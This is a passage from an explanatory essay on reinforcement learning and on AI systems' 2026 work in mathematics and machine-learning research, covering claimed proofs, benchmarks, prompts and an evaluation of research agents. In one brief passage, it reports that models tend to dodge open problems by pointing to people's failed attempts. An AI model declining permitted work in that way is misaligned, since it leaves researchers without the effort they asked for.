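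Most research has no automatic checker. If a model writes 256 proposals for a new drug and 5 would work, people have to find those 5 through laboratory work and trials. Historical explanations and new theories may never get a decisive test. Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling are therefore strongest in formal mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check the result. Some models trained this way have produced new results in these fields.

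### Elicitation or new learning

On the elicitation reading, RL makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The evidence for this is good for problems the base model can solve within a few hundred tries. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10% of the held-out competition problems on one try and 69% at least once in 256 tries. Power sampling and low temperatures recovered some of this ability without further training. These results support the claim that text predictors can do more than an ordinary prompt shows.

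These results give less support to prompting as a way to draw out a base model's abilities. The successful methods used plain prompts and relied on hundreds of tries with an answer key, extra computation, or millions of rewarded attempts. Prompting the model as a superior author would have to raise its chance of success on a single try. A tenfold increase would be valuable if that chance started at 2%, but would make no practical difference if it started at one in a billion.

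On the other reading, RL adds abilities that the base model did not have. The studies of combined skills and long solutions give this some support but disagree about how much the model must already know. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that the limit's severity depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. If this reading is right, the success of reasoning models is not evidence that a predictor writing as a genius could have done the same work, because the model acquired the ability by practising.

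The 50-step example fits both readings. The base model could already do each step, but it could not produce the complete solution in any feasible number of tries. Much research may be like this, with familiar steps in a long and unfamiliar order. A user who prompts a base model for such work would get an imitation of research, with mostly correct steps and a wrong conclusion. RL could make the steps reliable enough to reach the right conclusion if the model can practise on shorter problems of the same kind and someone can check the answers.

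## Mathematics and machine-learning research by AI systems in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The systems were reasoning models, some of them working as groups of agents (copies of a model that can run code, keep notes and send each other messages). Their results are the best evidence so far that a system that began as a text predictor can produce something its training data didn't contain. The results support superior-author prompts only if such prompts helped to produce them.

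### From one disproof to 722 manuscripts

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics. The company found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

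That summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a claim from the 1970s about loops in networks. According to The Decoder, 64 agents took just under an hour. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step.

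The most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including this one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims to prove that it can. In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its energy stays finite.

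OpenAI's account of the work runs as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, the company set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones.
2. Different groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Some looked for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI gave this solution to the Navier–Stokes groups and moved agents from other problems to join them.
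4. OpenAI used its Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the question as resolved, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The dispute concerns Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had solved a version of the problem without viscosity and with an external force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they got that result first. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents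 saw their work before they published it, and that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. It considers it unlikely, but says it can't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Checking the proof in Lean can confirm that it is valid, but not where its ideas came from.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given an internal model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture were exceptions.

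Checking has been slower than publication. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about famous problems. A group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that this was not an endorsement. The group has asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other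 researchers can't use.

### New results from known methods

Many of the proofs combine existing ideas. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the Cycle Double Cover proof needed surprisingly few new ideas because it took methods people had already tried slightly further. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people from spending time on it, so an easy solution goes unnoticed. Another Scientific American article traces the key step of an Astra result to papers from 2016 and 2019, though a co-author of the later paper called the step creative.

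The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is harder to describe as a small extension. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew its main tools, but the use of those tools on a question about points in a plane was a surprise. The number theorist Arul Shankar took the proof as evidence that models can have original ideas. Like the text predictor in the experiments with fictional companies and founders, the models that produced these proofs combined ideas from separate sources, but they used far longer chains of reasoning and had much more training. It is still unclear whether a model could invent a method that owes little to earlier ones, and mathematicians would struggle to agree on which human proofs meet that standard.

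### How often attempts succeed

A list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to measure this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on the site, picking those that seemed hardest and most interesting and that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

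Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It could run code, delegate work to other agents and consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline, but had no internet access. To succeed, it had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program then checked that the proof was valid, used only permitted assumptions and proved exactly the required statement. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

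These scores may understate mathematical ability, since a system can find a sound argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. The budget was also small compared with OpenAI's effort on Navier–Stokes. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. No model Epoch AI had tested was trained on data from after June, so none could have learned these solutions. The rise from two to 17 reflects a stronger model as well as different budgets and procedures, and nobody has separated their effects.

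Two other studies counted failures as well as successes. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model attempted 100 problems in geometric analysis. Eight had already been solved, and the study excluded five more from the main count. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, and the researchers formalized the proofs in Lean. The model had estimated its chance of success at 50% or more on every problem, so its confidence was a poor predictor of success. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested GPT models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these answers survived review by a language model, but no expert checked them.

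| Test | Questions attempted | Solved | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | Lean |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, each of four other systems | 68 | 0 | Lean |
| *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* | 87 | 9 | Lean |
| *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* | 200 | about 105 | A language model |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 families of results | Lean, for about 42% of main results |

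The rows cannot be used to rank the systems because the questions differ too much in difficulty. Randomly chosen conjectures include many that hardly anyone has tried to prove, while Bloom looked for those that people had tried hardest to prove without success. The fourth row also relies on the weakest check. Still, even the strongest systems failed on most hard questions chosen in advance.

### What developers told the models

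OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* gives the full instructions for one successful attempt. One sentence resembles a superior-author prompt: "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." The instructions otherwise contain no praise for the model, no invented author and no later date.

The rest defines the problem and organises the search. Up to 64 agents should begin with different approaches, and most of them shouldn't know which approach currently looks best. When a route ends at an unproved step as hard as the conjecture, the main agent should mark the route as blocked until someone proposes a new idea. Other agents should attack each candidate proof, looking for particular errors such as circular reasoning. The system should spend at least eight hours before giving up. It may search the web for standard theorems, but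 it must not look up whether the conjecture is open or answer that it is open.

The sentence about an existing proof has a different purpose from the endorsements Jermyn hoped would steer a base model's predictions. The prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a post-trained model, to adopt an assumption while it worked, probably to stop it from giving up. Scientific American reports that, in many mathematicians' experience, models try to avoid open problems by pointing to people's failed attempts. GPT-3.5 had done much the same with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Sutherland thinks most of the prompt serves to make the model put in the necessary effort.

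A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model seriously tries to prove a conjecture in 10% of its attempts and otherwise explains why the problem is hard. If 2% of serious tries succeed, the overall success rate is 0.2%. A sentence in the prompt that makes every attempt serious would raise the rate tenfold to 2%, although the model is no better at mathematics. If serious tries never succeed, the sentence doesn't help.

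The assumption can also be wrong. Erdős's conjecture about unit distances was false, so telling agents that a proof of it existed would have sent all of them in the wrong direction. OpenAI avoided this risk with Navier–Stokes by assigning the two possible answers to separate groups of agents, although this wasted some computation.

OpenAI published no comparison of the Cycle Double Cover prompt with and without the assumption, so the assumption's effect is unknown. Researchers have measured a few other parts of the method. OpenAI tested how often its models solved the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computation. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses conjectures about whole-number sequences, compared a basic agent with one that could delegate work and one that could search the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither ability improved accuracy on those conjectures.

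The evidence on other prompts is patchy:

- **The October manuscripts.** The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI has not published the prompts, although, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose them.
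- **Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI describes the prompts in general terms but has not printed them in its announcement. It offered to show them to Alpöge and Buckmaster.
- **First Proof.** This is a set of research questions whose authors had solved them but not published the answers. An unofficial website, *10 Problems*, prints prompts for attempting them and for grading the attempts. The grading prompt begins by calling the model "an expert grader and mathematician", so here the flattering role went to the checker.
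- **Cryptography.** Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic prompt for finding weaknesses in ciphers, which told Claude not to look for "low hanging fruit". The quoted words ask for better work without describing a better author.
- **An amateur's question.** Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how a man named Price gave ChatGPT an Erdős problem without knowing its history and got what looked like a correct solution.

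The unpublished prompts could contain praise or a claim that someone had already found the answer. If OpenAI used the same wording for thousands of problems, that wording can't explain why the model solved some and failed on others, but it might have raised the overall success rate. Nobody outside the company can test this without the prompts and the model. OpenAI's disclosures show that long reasoning and large numbers of problems or agents contributed to these results, but nothing in the public record shows that prompting the model to write as a genius did.

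### Two questions from machine learning

Most research does not involve proving a conjecture. In 2025, developers tried to show that AI systems could do such work by submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review. One of three manuscripts from AI Scientist-v2, a newer version of The AI Scientist, scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But reviewers have little time for each paper, and when the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

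Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, review that record and propose a stricter test. They found two research teams with finished papers that were not yet public, gave AI agents the same questions, and had those teams grade the results. The agents could not have learned the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same question. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

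Each question went to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. They were told reviewers would judge the paper by the standards of NeurIPS. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented data, so the papers, unlike the fabricated research Galactica wrote, reported real experiments, but those experiments didn't support the papers' conclusions.

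The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, on small or artificial data sets, and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. One author called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget unspent.

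A second model, instructed to review the papers as a referee, never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though it mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not rethink their experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own agent software to see whether the choice of model or software explained the result. The model failed in nearly all the same ways, even though it had proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. A system can therefore settle a famous mathematical question and still do poor research on an open-ended one.

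### Why checkable fields may be easier

An agent trying to prove a conjecture knows exactly what to produce and can use Lean to check whether it has succeeded. The machine-learning agents had to decide for themselves which experiment would answer the question, how much data it needed and when the answer was good enough, and they made their mistakes in those decisions.

A failed test is also harder to interpret in an experimental field than in mathematics. If a new detection method works but a small experiment would show this only 30% of the time, an agent that drops ideas after one failed experiment would drop this one 70% of the time, and nothing would later reveal the mistake. In mathematics, a proposed counterexample either satisfies the conditions or doesn't, and failing to prove a conjecture leaves it open, so the agent can try again.

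Checking also makes it easier to discard failures. OpenAI could try about 4,000 problems because machines could do much of the sorting, whereas Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because experts needed days to review each one. Reinforcement learning also benefits from checking. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model able to judge research reliably could provide the rewards for training on AI research. They couldn't tell whether their own AI reviewer was that reliable or simply rejected everything, because their sample contained no good paper.

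Mathematics without Lean falls between these cases. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that such research-level arguments are hard to verify without experts. In the second round of First Proof, thirty referees read 39 submissions from four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Judging the proofs was slow, but the referees could check whether each step followed.

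Some of the contrast may come from selection. OpenAI's manuscripts are the results it thought worth publishing from thousands of attempts, while the two machine-learning questions were fixed beforehand. Bloom's 68 conjectures were also fixed beforehand, and Astra failed on 66 of them. If someone gave agents 4,000 open-ended questions, the best few hundred papers might look much better than these two. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers.
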